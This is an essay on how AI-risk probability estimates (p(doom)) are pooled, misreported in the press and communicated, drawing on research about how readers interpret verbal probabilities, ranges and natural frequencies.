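|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
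| Extinction, major population decline or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 35% | 34.8% |

For the first outcome, one rule gives a result six times as high as the other. The median doesn't help when a panel is split into two camps of about the same size. If eleven people say 20% and ten say 0.12%, the median is 20%, but it drops to 0.12% if one of the eleven switches to the lower estimate.

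For the second outcome, the pooling rules give almost the same figure because the two groups' estimates are close. The skeptics' estimate for this wider set of outcomes over the longer period was 250 times their estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100, while the worried group's estimate only doubled. A pooled figure of 1.7% or 10.1% for the first question would hide how much the skeptics' answer depended on the period and the outcome, and neither group believed either figure.

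## How particular estimates changed as they were retold

Retelling can turn one person's estimate into a claim that person doesn't believe, just as pooling can turn many people's answers into a figure that none of them believes. Retellings usually keep the percentage but change the event it refers to, the period it covers or the doubts the speaker expressed.

### Dario Amodei's 25%

At a conference in September 2025, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, for his p(doom). Amodei replied, "I really hate that term." According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

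In the quoted answer, Amodei gave no specific event or deadline. Axios explained p(doom) as the probability that "things go south with AI", and "specifically that it destroys humanity". The first part of this explanation fits what Amodei said, but the second is much narrower.

A year later the Forecasting Research Institute announced its AIRO dashboard. The announcement began by saying that Amodei had given a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, and it linked to the Axios report. The institute had presented Axios's explanation of the term as Amodei's own forecast and added a time frame that isn't in the report.

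Amodei's 25% probably covers many kinds of disaster, including extinction. The institute had some reason to read it as extinction alone, since VandeHei asked for p(doom), which many people use to mean extinction, and Amodei answered with a number. But Amodei had just objected to the term, and he described the outcome in his own words. His 25% and 75% also add up to 100%, so if the 25% covered only extinction, every future in which humanity survives would have to go really, really well. That would leave no room for a permanent dictatorship or a war that kills a billion people. Even on the broader reading, the two figures leave no room for mediocre futures, so Amodei was presumably speaking loosely.

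The change matters because the announcement contrasts Amodei's figure with the LEAP experts' 2% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Extinction would count as such a catastrophe, so if Amodei gave extinction 25% over about the same period, he would have to give the experts' event at least 25%, more than twelve times their estimate. But he actually gave 25% to things going badly. Mass death is only one way that could happen, so he should give it at most 25%, and perhaps much less by 2050. If he gave 4% to mass death by 2050 and 21% to all other bad outcomes, his estimate for the experts' event would be only twice theirs.

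Axios had equated p(doom) with extinction before the interview. Its *Behind the Curtain* column had put Amodei's p(doom) at 10–25%, then said that the makers of AI see a 1 in 10, "maybe 1 in 5", chance that it wipes out our species.

Reports of the 2025 interview made the outcome Amodei described sound either more severe or milder. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described a society-ending disaster, and explained that Amodei meant existential risks, badly misused AI and "runaway outcomes". The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* described a far milder event, in which AI "could threaten job losses and security risks". Amodei can hardly have meant that, because he warned in the same interview that white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years, so he must think a threat to jobs is much more likely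 than 25%. Near its end, the Windows Central article instead gives a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all".

Amodei returned to the subject in a Bloomberg interview in June 2026. The summary that accompanies the transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), gives his estimate as a 10–25% chance of "civilizational collapse". Billions of people could survive a collapse and might eventually rebuild. Earlier in the interview, Amodei complained that his warnings about jobs "always get cut out of context to three seconds". He said he had always added that he didn't know what would happen, and had always talked about how people could respond.

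By September 2026 Axios was more careful. One article gave Amodei's estimate as a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and another quoted his words "really, really badly". That month Shendruk, who dismisses all such figures as hunches, defined p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and listed Amodei at 10–25%.

| Version | Figure | Described as the chance that |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
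| Axios, explaining the term | 25% | AI destroys humanity |
| TechRadar | 25% | AI leads to a society-ending disaster |
| Windows Central, headline | 25% | AI threatens jobs and security |
| Interview summary, June 2026 | 10–25% | Civilization collapses |
| Axios, September 2026 | 10–25% | The outcome is catastrophic |
| Shendruk, September 2026 | 10–25% | Humanity goes extinct |
| Forecasting Research Institute, September 2026 | 25% | Humanity goes extinct within a few decades |

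*The Economics of p(doom)* does something more unusual with Amodei's number and splits it into parts that he never gave. In the paper's model, doom requires that transformative AI arrives and takes over. The AI must also either be misaligned from the start or go wrong later in a way that nobody can correct. To match Amodei's 10–25%, the two economists who wrote the paper assume that transformative AI is certain to arrive. They give a 30% chance of takeover, a 30% chance that an AI that takes over is misaligned from the start, and a 50% chance that an aligned one can't be corrected later:

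0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 20%.

The economists say that these inputs are only illustrations and that readers should not attribute them to Amodei. In their table, an agnostic who answers 50% to all four questions gets almost the same total, 19%, but thinks transformative AI may never come and, if it does, puts the chance of a takeover at 50% rather than 30%. Readers therefore can't infer the beliefs behind an estimate from the total alone. The model also leaves out accidents and misuse by people, so if Amodei's estimate included those, no choice of inputs would represent it correctly.

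### Toby Ord's one in six

In 2020, Toby Ord estimated a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century, but *The Economics of p(doom)* reports this as the chance of human extinction by 2100.

The economists evidently knew that Ord's estimate covers more than extinction. They quote his definition in a footnote and explain that it includes futures in which people survive in a drastically worse state. In another footnote they say that p(doom) typically refers to extinction within the twenty-first century, but in the main text they define it as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Using several definitions in one paper made it easy to attach Ord's number to the wrong one.

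Both changes should have lowered the number. A century from 2020 ends in 2120, so a deadline of 2100 removes a fifth of the period. If the risk is the same every year, that alone reduces it to

1 − (5/6)^0.8 ≈ 13.6%.

Counting only extinction lowers the estimate by an amount that depends on how much of the risk comes from catastrophes that people survive. If that share were a quarter, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 10%, and a reader who took the paper's 16.7% at face value would overstate Ord's estimate of extinction by almost two thirds.

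### Three numbers from one Christiano interview

In the spring of 2023, Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's language model alignment team, estimated on the podcast Bankless that there was a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die. He also said that "overall" the chance of doom might be closer to 50-50 shortly after AI systems reach human level.

Reporters chose different parts of this for their headlines. *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) kept the range, the takeover and the deaths. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* kept only the top of the range and replaced the event with the vaguer word "apocalypse". TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* used the 50%, which it took from a Business Insider report on the podcast.

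All three figures come from Christiano's statements, but someone who saw only the headlines would have no reason to think they described the same opinions. His written list from that April shows that two of them don't match the event he had in mind. He gave an 11% chance to a takeover that kills most people, so the "20% chance of AI apocalypse" is nearly double his estimate.

The spoken 50-50 probably corresponds to the list's 46% for an irreversibly bad future. Most people survive in more than half of those futures, but TechRadar presented the 50% as the chance that AI leads to the doom of humankind. The Independent wrote of the destruction of humanity, though it kept the condition that AI first reaches human level.

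Some reports also changed the speaker's credentials. TechRadar's headline and The Independent both called Christiano one of ChatGPT's creators, but he left OpenAI in 2021, as Bove notes, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The label gave his warning the authority of an inventor speaking about his own invention, which was at least partly undeserved.

Christiano posted a list clarifying his estimates before Bove's article came out on May 3. The list was still available in 2026, but *The Economics of p(doom)* put his estimate at "about 50%" that year. That paper counts only extinction or permanent disempowerment after an AI takeover, so his 22% for takeover would have been a much closer match.

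### Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20%

The 10–20% range attributed to Geoffrey Hinton has been reported as the probability of different events. One Axios article from September 2026 gave it as the chance that AI causes human extinction, while another from the same week gave it simply as his p(doom). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, called it the odds of "AI-driven catastrophe".

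The date is just as unclear. Lichtenberg mentions the estimate in a sentence about Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023, but the second Axios article cites a CNN interview from August 2026. Hinton may have given the same range both times, apparently seeing no reason to revise it even though AI had changed enormously in between. Otherwise, some readers have the wrong idea of what he thought in 2023.

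Retellings of Hinton's estimate can easily leave out his own opinion of such numbers. "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess," he told CNN, and he described the guesses as a gut feeling. A list that puts "10–20%" beside his name makes the estimate look firmer than he thinks it is.

*The Economics of p(doom)* gives Hinton's estimate as 50%, while the two Axios articles give it as 10–20%. The difference may not be an error, because Hinton could consistently hold 50% on his own reasoning and 10–20% after allowing for colleagues who disagree. But each source gives only one figure, so its readers would not know there was another.

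Yann LeCun, a prominent skeptic, made a rough comparison that was turned into a number. Axios reports him as saying that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The economics paper lists him at "a confident 0%" in the text and at under 0.01% in a table. A probability of 0% would mean that no evidence could change his mind, which is a much stronger position than his comparison with nuclear war.

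### The September 2026 posts

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted both posts and one from their colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes".

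Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares this with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024.

Hubinger's estimate was far more specific than Amodei's. He stated the event, the cause and the period, and made clear that the number was his own. Some journalists reported all of this. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, wrote that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at greater than 10 percent. Most other reports also included the event, but they often left out another of these details.

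*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped the words "more than" from Hubinger's estimate, turning a minimum into a point estimate. Hubinger's post would be consistent with a risk of 11% or 40%. The article's summary also added a condition that isn't in the post, that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards". A reader who thought proper safeguards were 50% likely, and that they would remove the danger, would conclude that the overall risk was 5%, half of Hubinger's minimum.

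Other headlines expressed uncertainty twice. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* combined Hubinger's percentage with the "could" from his previous sentence. Taken literally, this is the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, whereas Hubinger was estimating the chance that it kills everyone. If AI had a 10% chance of gaining that ability and a 50% chance of using it once it did, the chance that it kills everyone would be 5%. Most readers probably understood what the headlines meant. The CBS headline also left out the ten-year period.

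Reports confused Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's in both directions. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, attributed Hubinger's ten-year deadline to Coxon, who had written about the end of the decade. Shendruk did the opposite, attaching a 2030 deadline to Hubinger's 10% estimate. Axios opened its first report by saying that three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". Hubinger hadn't written that, but the posts themselves came immediately afterward, so readers could check.

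A personal estimate also became a collective one. In a television interview carried by OPB, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar summed up Hubinger's message as "we think there's a more than 10 percent chance" of extinction within a decade. Hubinger had used "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone, but "I personally" for the percentage. Neither Coxon nor Marks gave a number in the posts that Axios quoted. Their colleagues' estimates may be well above or below 10%, and Hubinger's post doesn't show which is more common.

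Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", as the British radio station Gaydio reported. He was worried about superintelligence, which might arise if AI systems build smarter versions of themselves, and he said this was happening faster than expected. The 2026 International AI Safety Report similarly found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. When a news story leaves out the distinction between current and future systems, readers can take "AI could kill all humans" as a claim about the chatbots people already use.

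One version treated the forecast as a threat. Under a headline accusing Anthropic of threatening to kill billions of people, the writer Cal Newport objected that the company's engineers had announced the danger and then said they had no interest in stopping. A threat expresses an intention, but Hubinger was describing an outcome he works to prevent. People can still reasonably criticize a company for building something its own staff consider this dangerous.

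Christiano warned that most people could die if humanity permanently lost control of superintelligence. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted "most people could die" correctly in its text, but presented this as support for a warning of extinction, which would mean everyone dying.

So many reports in a few days can make a claim seem better supported than it is. A hundred articles that accurately quote Hubinger's 10% still contain only one person's estimate. Lichtenberg discusses the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a belief, true or false, seems more plausible the more often people hear it.

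Examples like these show how an estimate's meaning changes, but not how often. Altered versions attract attention, so a search for them will miss many accurate ones. To measure how often estimates are altered, researchers would have to compare a random sample of articles with the original statements, scoring the event, period, condition and speaker separately. They would also have to score headlines separately from the text, since several of the articles above have misleading headlines but get the details right.

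### What policymakers did with the figures

In 2023, the organizers of a US Senate forum on AI asked participants for their p(doom). Unless the organizers also specified an event and a period, the answers would have had the same problem as the published lists.

The clearest political use of Hubinger's estimate came from Britain, where Darren Jones, a former minister, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a new multinational treaty on AI, according to Gaydio. In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", according to Lichtenberg. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators on what he called AI's "extraordinary dangers".

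Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that everyone dies is a good reason to look for ways to reduce the risk. But it doesn't show how much a treaty would help, even if a politician quotes it accurately. Judging that requires separate estimates of the risk with a treaty and the risk without one, and Hubinger's figure combines the two.

Suppose his estimate were exactly 10%, and that he expected an effective treaty with a probability of 20%. If he thought a treaty would halve the risk, his estimate x for a world without one would satisfy

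0.8 × x + 0.2 × 0.5x = 10%, so x ≈ 11.1%.

Hubinger's overall estimate would be 10% whether he thought a treaty would reduce the risk from 11.1% to about 5.6% or thought it would make no difference. A minister who wanted to cite his judgment in favor of a treaty would therefore need to ask him for separate estimates of the risk with and without one.

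## Words, single numbers, ranges, or no number

If an estimate can change its meaning several times in a month, perhaps experts should stop giving figures. Several critics of p(doom) want experts to stop quoting it, but for different reasons. Some think nobody knows enough about AI to put a percentage on the danger. Others accept percentages but object to the term. Defenders of numbers reply that a warning in words also expresses a probability, but listeners have to guess what it is.

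### Are the numbers good enough for governments?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly from political legitimacy. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and a probability alone is not enough. If two forecasters announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence before doing anything. Narayanan and Kapoor want the same standard for AI. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly would hurt companies and researchers who rely on them, and they could reasonably reject a ban based on a hunch.

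The hunches also vary widely. AI experts in the 2022 persuasion tournament spent months trying to change one another's minds. Afterward, a quarter of them put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

A good record on other questions is weak support for an unexplained estimate of a small risk, because it can hide large errors about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who work on separate sets of questions. Both know the true probability of every event, and the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F reports them exactly, but G never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. This affects only about one question in a hundred, and the error is at most one percentage point. Under squared-error scoring, G loses about 0.0000003 points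 per question on average, while luck typically moves the score on a single question by about 0.3. It would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F scored better.

The trillion depends on the setup, because ordinary questions drown out the rare events. Suppose G gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability was one in a million. If the 1% were right, about three of them should happen, and the chance that none did would be only

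0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore expose G. But they couldn't show that skill on those questions extends to questions about AI, so this part of the objection is still valid.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it. They add that some scoring rules set no limit on the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to guess high. The scoring argument is weak, because someone who finds risks of 0.1% and 10% equally plausible should report the average, about 5%, and that isn't an exaggeration. The argument about who enters the field is harder to answer. A few elections would reveal election forecasters' bias toward one party, but nothing comparable will correct a bias about extinction.

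*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which raises the question of how much. A reader of their essay added that if nobody can estimate the risk, governments should want policies that work well if it is high, not only policies that work well if it is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. This principle about government applies equally to warnings without numbers.

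Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of a number failing to inform comes from Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for figures about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They disagree with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement but prefer its bluntness, since it ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war without giving a probability.

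Khan's remark also supports giving a number. If she had only called herself an optimist, readers would not have learned that she put the chance of doom at 15%.

### How precise a decision needs the number to be

Governments can't avoid judging likelihoods by declining to state them. Suppose a safety rule would cost $100 billion and would cut the risk of a disaster that kills 800 million people by a tenth. At $2.2 million per death, the Forecasting Research Institute's rate, the disaster would cost $1,760 trillion. The rule is worth its price if the probability p of the disaster satisfies

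p × 10% × $1,760 trillion > $100 billion, so p > 0.06%.

The rule is worth its cost whether the risk is 3% or 12%, so a minister doesn't have to choose between those figures. The decision depends on whether the risk is nearer 1% or 0.01%. A minister who rejects the rule as poor value is treating the risk as below 0.06%, or doubting that the rule would reduce it by a tenth, even if the announcement gives no number.

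The same calculation illustrates what Narayanan and Kapoor fear, because a risk of 0.06%, which nobody can measure, is enough to justify spending $100 billion. If the stakes include everyone who might ever be born, almost any probability justifies almost any measure. The two compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely God's existence seems, because the possible reward is infinite. The 10% reduction is also a guess. Break-even calculations like this one are most useful for showing which guesses a decision depends on.

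Numbers also make it possible to catch mistakes. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* imagines a person who puts AI's existential risk at one in a million and sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, the person would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. The post presents these as reasonable views, but they contradict each other. The futures with an attack would by themselves contribute

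1% × 0.1% = 0.001%,

or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's total. The slip supports the post's argument, because nobody could have found it if the person had said "very unlikely, but a big cyberattack would worry me a lot more".

Changes over time are also easier to follow in numbers. The post cites a Metaculus question about whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on December 15, 2021, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11. Over the same period, news readers had to interpret President Biden calling an invasion a "distinct possibility" and an Al Jazeera headline denying that it would happen. Russia invaded on February 24. But the Metaculus question had a specific event, a near deadline and fresh evidence every week, all of which most p(doom) figures lack.

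### Objections to "p(doom)" as a term

Isaac King argues for dropping "p(doom)" for reasons besides its ambiguity. Most people never put percentages on one-off events, so a listener who hears "30% chance of doom" has to accept both an unfamiliar claim and an unfamiliar way of stating it, and may reject both. King would tell a general audience that humanity is gambling with its life on an unproven technology, and would keep probabilities for people who are used to them. Some people also quote a high p(doom) to show that they belong to the group that worries about AI, and opponents use the same number to mock them.

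Yudkowsky, whom many people wrongly credit with inventing p(doom), dislikes it too. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his complaints. He argues that a useful probability would depend on what people do about the danger, and that two people with the same number may have completely different pictures of how AI will develop. He adds that most people have never practiced giving well-calibrated probabilities, and that forcing a rough intuition into a percentage may distort it. Above all, he thinks people exchange the figure at parties like a star sign, which puts pressure on them when they should be thinking calmly about the underlying questions.

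He suggests asking instead what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Participants in the discussion soon found this question ambiguous as well. It doesn't specify whether the United Nations, American regulators or the AI companies would carry out the policy. It also treats prevention as all or nothing. If a treaty would reduce the risk to 10%, someone still has to decide whether that probability is low enough to count as preventing extinction.

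One participant who works on preventing AI takeover thought "What's your P(AI takeover)?" was a perfectly reasonable question, but objected to p(doom) mainly because it mixes takeover with extinction and other outcomes. The post proposes separating the overall risk from the risk if somebody builds superintelligence soon with present techniques. A commenter warned that this conditional figure could be far too high, because developers will use different techniques by the time they build superintelligence.

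Harford asks what the forecasts are for. Some predictions are small talk, and others attract attention or build a reputation. In a story Harford retells, King Louis XI of France planned to execute his astrologer and first asked him when he would die. The astrologer saved his own life by predicting that he would die three days before the king.

An accurate forecast can still fail to help. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not think seriously about whether customers would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. An accurate p(doom) could be just as unhelpful to a government that has to choose between guarding AI laboratories, screening orders for dangerous DNA and keeping AI out of military command. The manufacturer's mistake was to forecast one total. It would have seen the problem if it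 had forecast demand for mainframes and small machines separately, and separate estimates for takeover and engineered pandemics could help the government in the same way.

Gold objects that when the head of alignment science at an AI company says "10%", journalists and the public assume that an expert has worked it out from evidence. He would rather have AI researchers warn people and explain how things could go wrong, without giving a number. He is right that a percentage can suggest more evidence than its author has, but his advice assumes that readers can gauge a danger well enough from words.

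### What readers take "likely" and "very unlikely" to mean

For years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has compromised between words and numbers by describing likelihoods in words and publishing a table that gives each phrase a range of probabilities. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how readers understand these phrases in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked them to estimate the probability that the writers had in mind in each one. Some volunteers had no guide, some could open the IPCC's table whenever they liked, and some saw a numerical range beside the phrase.

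| Phrase | What the IPCC means | Median reading, no number in the sentence | Median reading, number in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no number, the typical reader took "very unlikely" to mean the same as "unlikely". A quarter of readers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. Printing the IPCC's range beside the phrase reduced the share of estimates outside that range from 53% to 41%. Three of the six "unlikely" and "very unlikely" sentences contained a double negative, which could have confused readers, but the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

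The pattern held in a much larger study, which Budescu (2016) summarized for the panel in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. The study collected almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the writers intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

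Adding numbers helped most with the extreme phrases. The share of estimates that matched the IPCC's meaning rose from about 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from about 19% to 37% for "very likely". Even so, nearly two thirds of the estimates fell outside the range printed in the sentence. Some people may have given their own opinion of the climate instead of the writers', or assumed that the writers were exaggerating. Budescu blames part of the mismatch on the IPCC's limits, which are more extreme than the everyday meanings of the words, and recommends changing those limits and printing a range every time.

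These results suggest that describing a small AI risk in words could make it sound larger. The LEAP experts' 2% estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2050 counts as "very unlikely" in the IPCC's vocabulary. If readers understood the phrase as the Illinois volunteers did, they would think the risk was about 33%, more than sixteen times the experts' figure. If a forecaster who was 97% sure of disaster wrote "very likely", the same readers would think the forecaster was less sure.

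Organizations define the same probability words differently. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the US intelligence community's guidelines, which define "very unlikely" as 5–20%. Khan's 15% would be "very unlikely" in an intelligence report but only "unlikely" in a climate report.

The stakes can also change what a probability word means. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters understood "likely" as 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. This may be because a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is high for someone about to ski down the slope. According to the review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, patients and others in medical studies took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average.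 A 10% risk of extinction could therefore be "high" to one listener and "rare" to another. Christiano called the risk of takeover "high", and his audience learned that he meant roughly 50% only because somebody asked.

The European Food Safety Authority reviewed this research when it wrote rules for its own scientists. Its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that the literature is unanimous in criticizing the use of words alone. This is a strong reason to add numbers to words, although the experiments also show that many readers misjudge the combination.

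### Whether a range costs the speaker trust

Experts who are unsure of a figure can give a range, but some fear this makes them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this concern in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers.

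In the first experiment, people read a single figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some also saw a range around it, and others saw a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 with the figure alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence.

Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, which is a small effect, and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically differ. Trust in the source of the number fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the sentence and hardly at all with the range. On the BBC website, readers who saw the unemployment rate given as 3.9% with the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians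 about as much as other readers did.

Unemployment is a measurement, and people might react differently to uncertainty in a forecast. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, covers both. In May 2020, 2,309 people in the United Kingdom read either an estimate of current daily deaths from COVID-19 or a forecast for the coming week. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, and some people also saw its range, 371 to 1,081. Adding a range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source, for either the estimate or the forecast. Saying that the number was uncertain without giving a range lowered trust in the number.

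In a larger survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries, which used only a current estimate, showing a range reduced trust in the number by just 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. Kerr and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number did.

An AI researcher who says "between 5% and 20%" probably loses less trust than one who says that nobody really knows. But people should trust an estimate less if it is a rough guess, and a good format lets them notice that it is one.

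A range of probabilities also differs from a range of deaths. A forecast of "between 371 and 1,081" deaths describes possible outcomes, and a week later anybody can check whether the true count was inside the range. If someone puts the risk that AI kills everyone at "between 5% and 20%", the range doesn't describe possible outcomes, because AI will either kill everyone or not. The speaker may mean that their own estimate changes from day to day, that most of their colleagues' estimates fall within the range, or that the risk is 5% with a strong treaty and 20% without one. If they mean the last, they should state those conditions.

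Readers may also overlook how wide a range is. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues used ranges of three sizes, the widest four times as wide as the narrowest, and people thought the number about equally uncertain each time. Budescu and colleagues found readers more sensitive to width. Those who saw a narrow range beside "very likely" gave limits 11 percentage points apart, compared with 23 points for those who saw a wide one. But the two studies set different tasks. Repeating the limits of a range is easier than judging how much doubt it expresses, and a reader of "1% to 50%" needs to judge the doubt.

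### Chances of winning and shares of the vote

A single percentage can mislead even if the event is clearly defined. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes showed in experiments published in 2020 that some people confuse a candidate's chance of winning an election with the candidate's share of the vote.

If polls give one of two candidates 52% of the vote, with a standard error of two points, that candidate's chance of winning is about 84%. Anyone who mistakes the 84% for a vote share will expect a landslide, even though the race is nearly tied.

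Outsiders may make the opposite mistake and underestimate the risk, because they are used to reading percentages as vote shares. A candidate with 10% of the vote in a two-way race has lost, but a candidate with a 10% chance of winning will win about one such race in ten. People who confuse the two may take "10% chance of extinction" to mean that extinction won't happen. Defining extinction more carefully wouldn't help them, because what they misunderstand is the percentage.

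None of the experiments described here asked about AI, so applying their results to p(doom) takes some guesswork. To test the formats directly, researchers could show randomly assigned groups the same forecast as "very unlikely", "2%", "1% to 5%", or "a 2% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050". Besides asking how worried people felt, they would need to ask how many people the disaster would kill, by what date, and how likely it was, because a format can frighten people without informing them.

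### Which objections a definition would answer

Replacing "my p(doom) is 10%" with a fuller sentence, such as "I think there is a 10% chance that AI kills every human by the end of 2036, allowing for whatever governments do about it", helps sort the objections, because it answers some of them but not others.

| Objection | Does the fuller sentence answer it? | Would words alone avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
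| "Doom" means different things to different people | Yes | No |
| The risk depends on what people do | Partly; a second figure for a specific policy is needed | Only if the warning names the policy |
| The same number can reflect different views of AI | No; the speaker has to give reasons or parts | No |
| There is little evidence behind the estimate | No | No, but the estimate looks less exact |
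| A percentage sounds like an expert measurement | No, unless the speaker calls it a guess | Mostly |
| People misread probabilities | Only in part | No; words cause misreadings of their own |

King's confusion over outcomes and the participant's complaint about mixing takeover with extinction concern a missing definition. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about evidence, Gold's about authority and Yudkowsky's about calibration are objections to the number itself. The reaction to Hubinger's post shows the difference. Hubinger had named the event and the period, so Gold had no reason to ask what he meant by doom and asked for his evidence instead.

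When an IPCC report calls a "large abrupt transition" in Atlantic currents very unlikely, two readers may disagree about what that means, either because they understand "very unlikely" differently or because they have different ideas of what is large and abrupt. Budescu and colleagues therefore advise writers to define the event as precisely as they can, and to use probabilities mainly for unambiguous events. By that standard, a writer could report a 10% chance that AI kills every human by the end of 2036, but would need to define "doom" before giving it a probability.

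## Formats that show how the parts fit together

A full definition makes one estimate clear, but a forecaster who gives several also has to show how they are related. Otherwise, readers of a list like Christiano's may add overlapping figures or mistake a part for the whole. Psychologists have spent three decades testing ways to present related probabilities, mostly using examples about medical tests, because understanding a test result requires combining several percentages.

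### Natural frequencies

Natural frequencies are risks stated as counts out of a total, such as 11 out of 100. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) compared them with percentages. In one of its problems, which resembles the earlier mammogram example, 1% of women have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women test positive. A woman with a positive result has a 7.8% chance of cancer.

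The frequency version describes 1,000 women. Ten have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 7.8%. Readers don't have to multiply by the base rate, because the counts already include it.

Sixty students at the University of Salzburg each worked on 15 such problems in two versions. An answer counted only if the number was right and the student's written work showed a valid method. The students solved 16% of the problems when the figures were percentages and 46% when they were frequencies. When the researchers supplied figures that were already combined, such as the 8 and the 103, the students solved 28% with percentages and 50% with frequencies.

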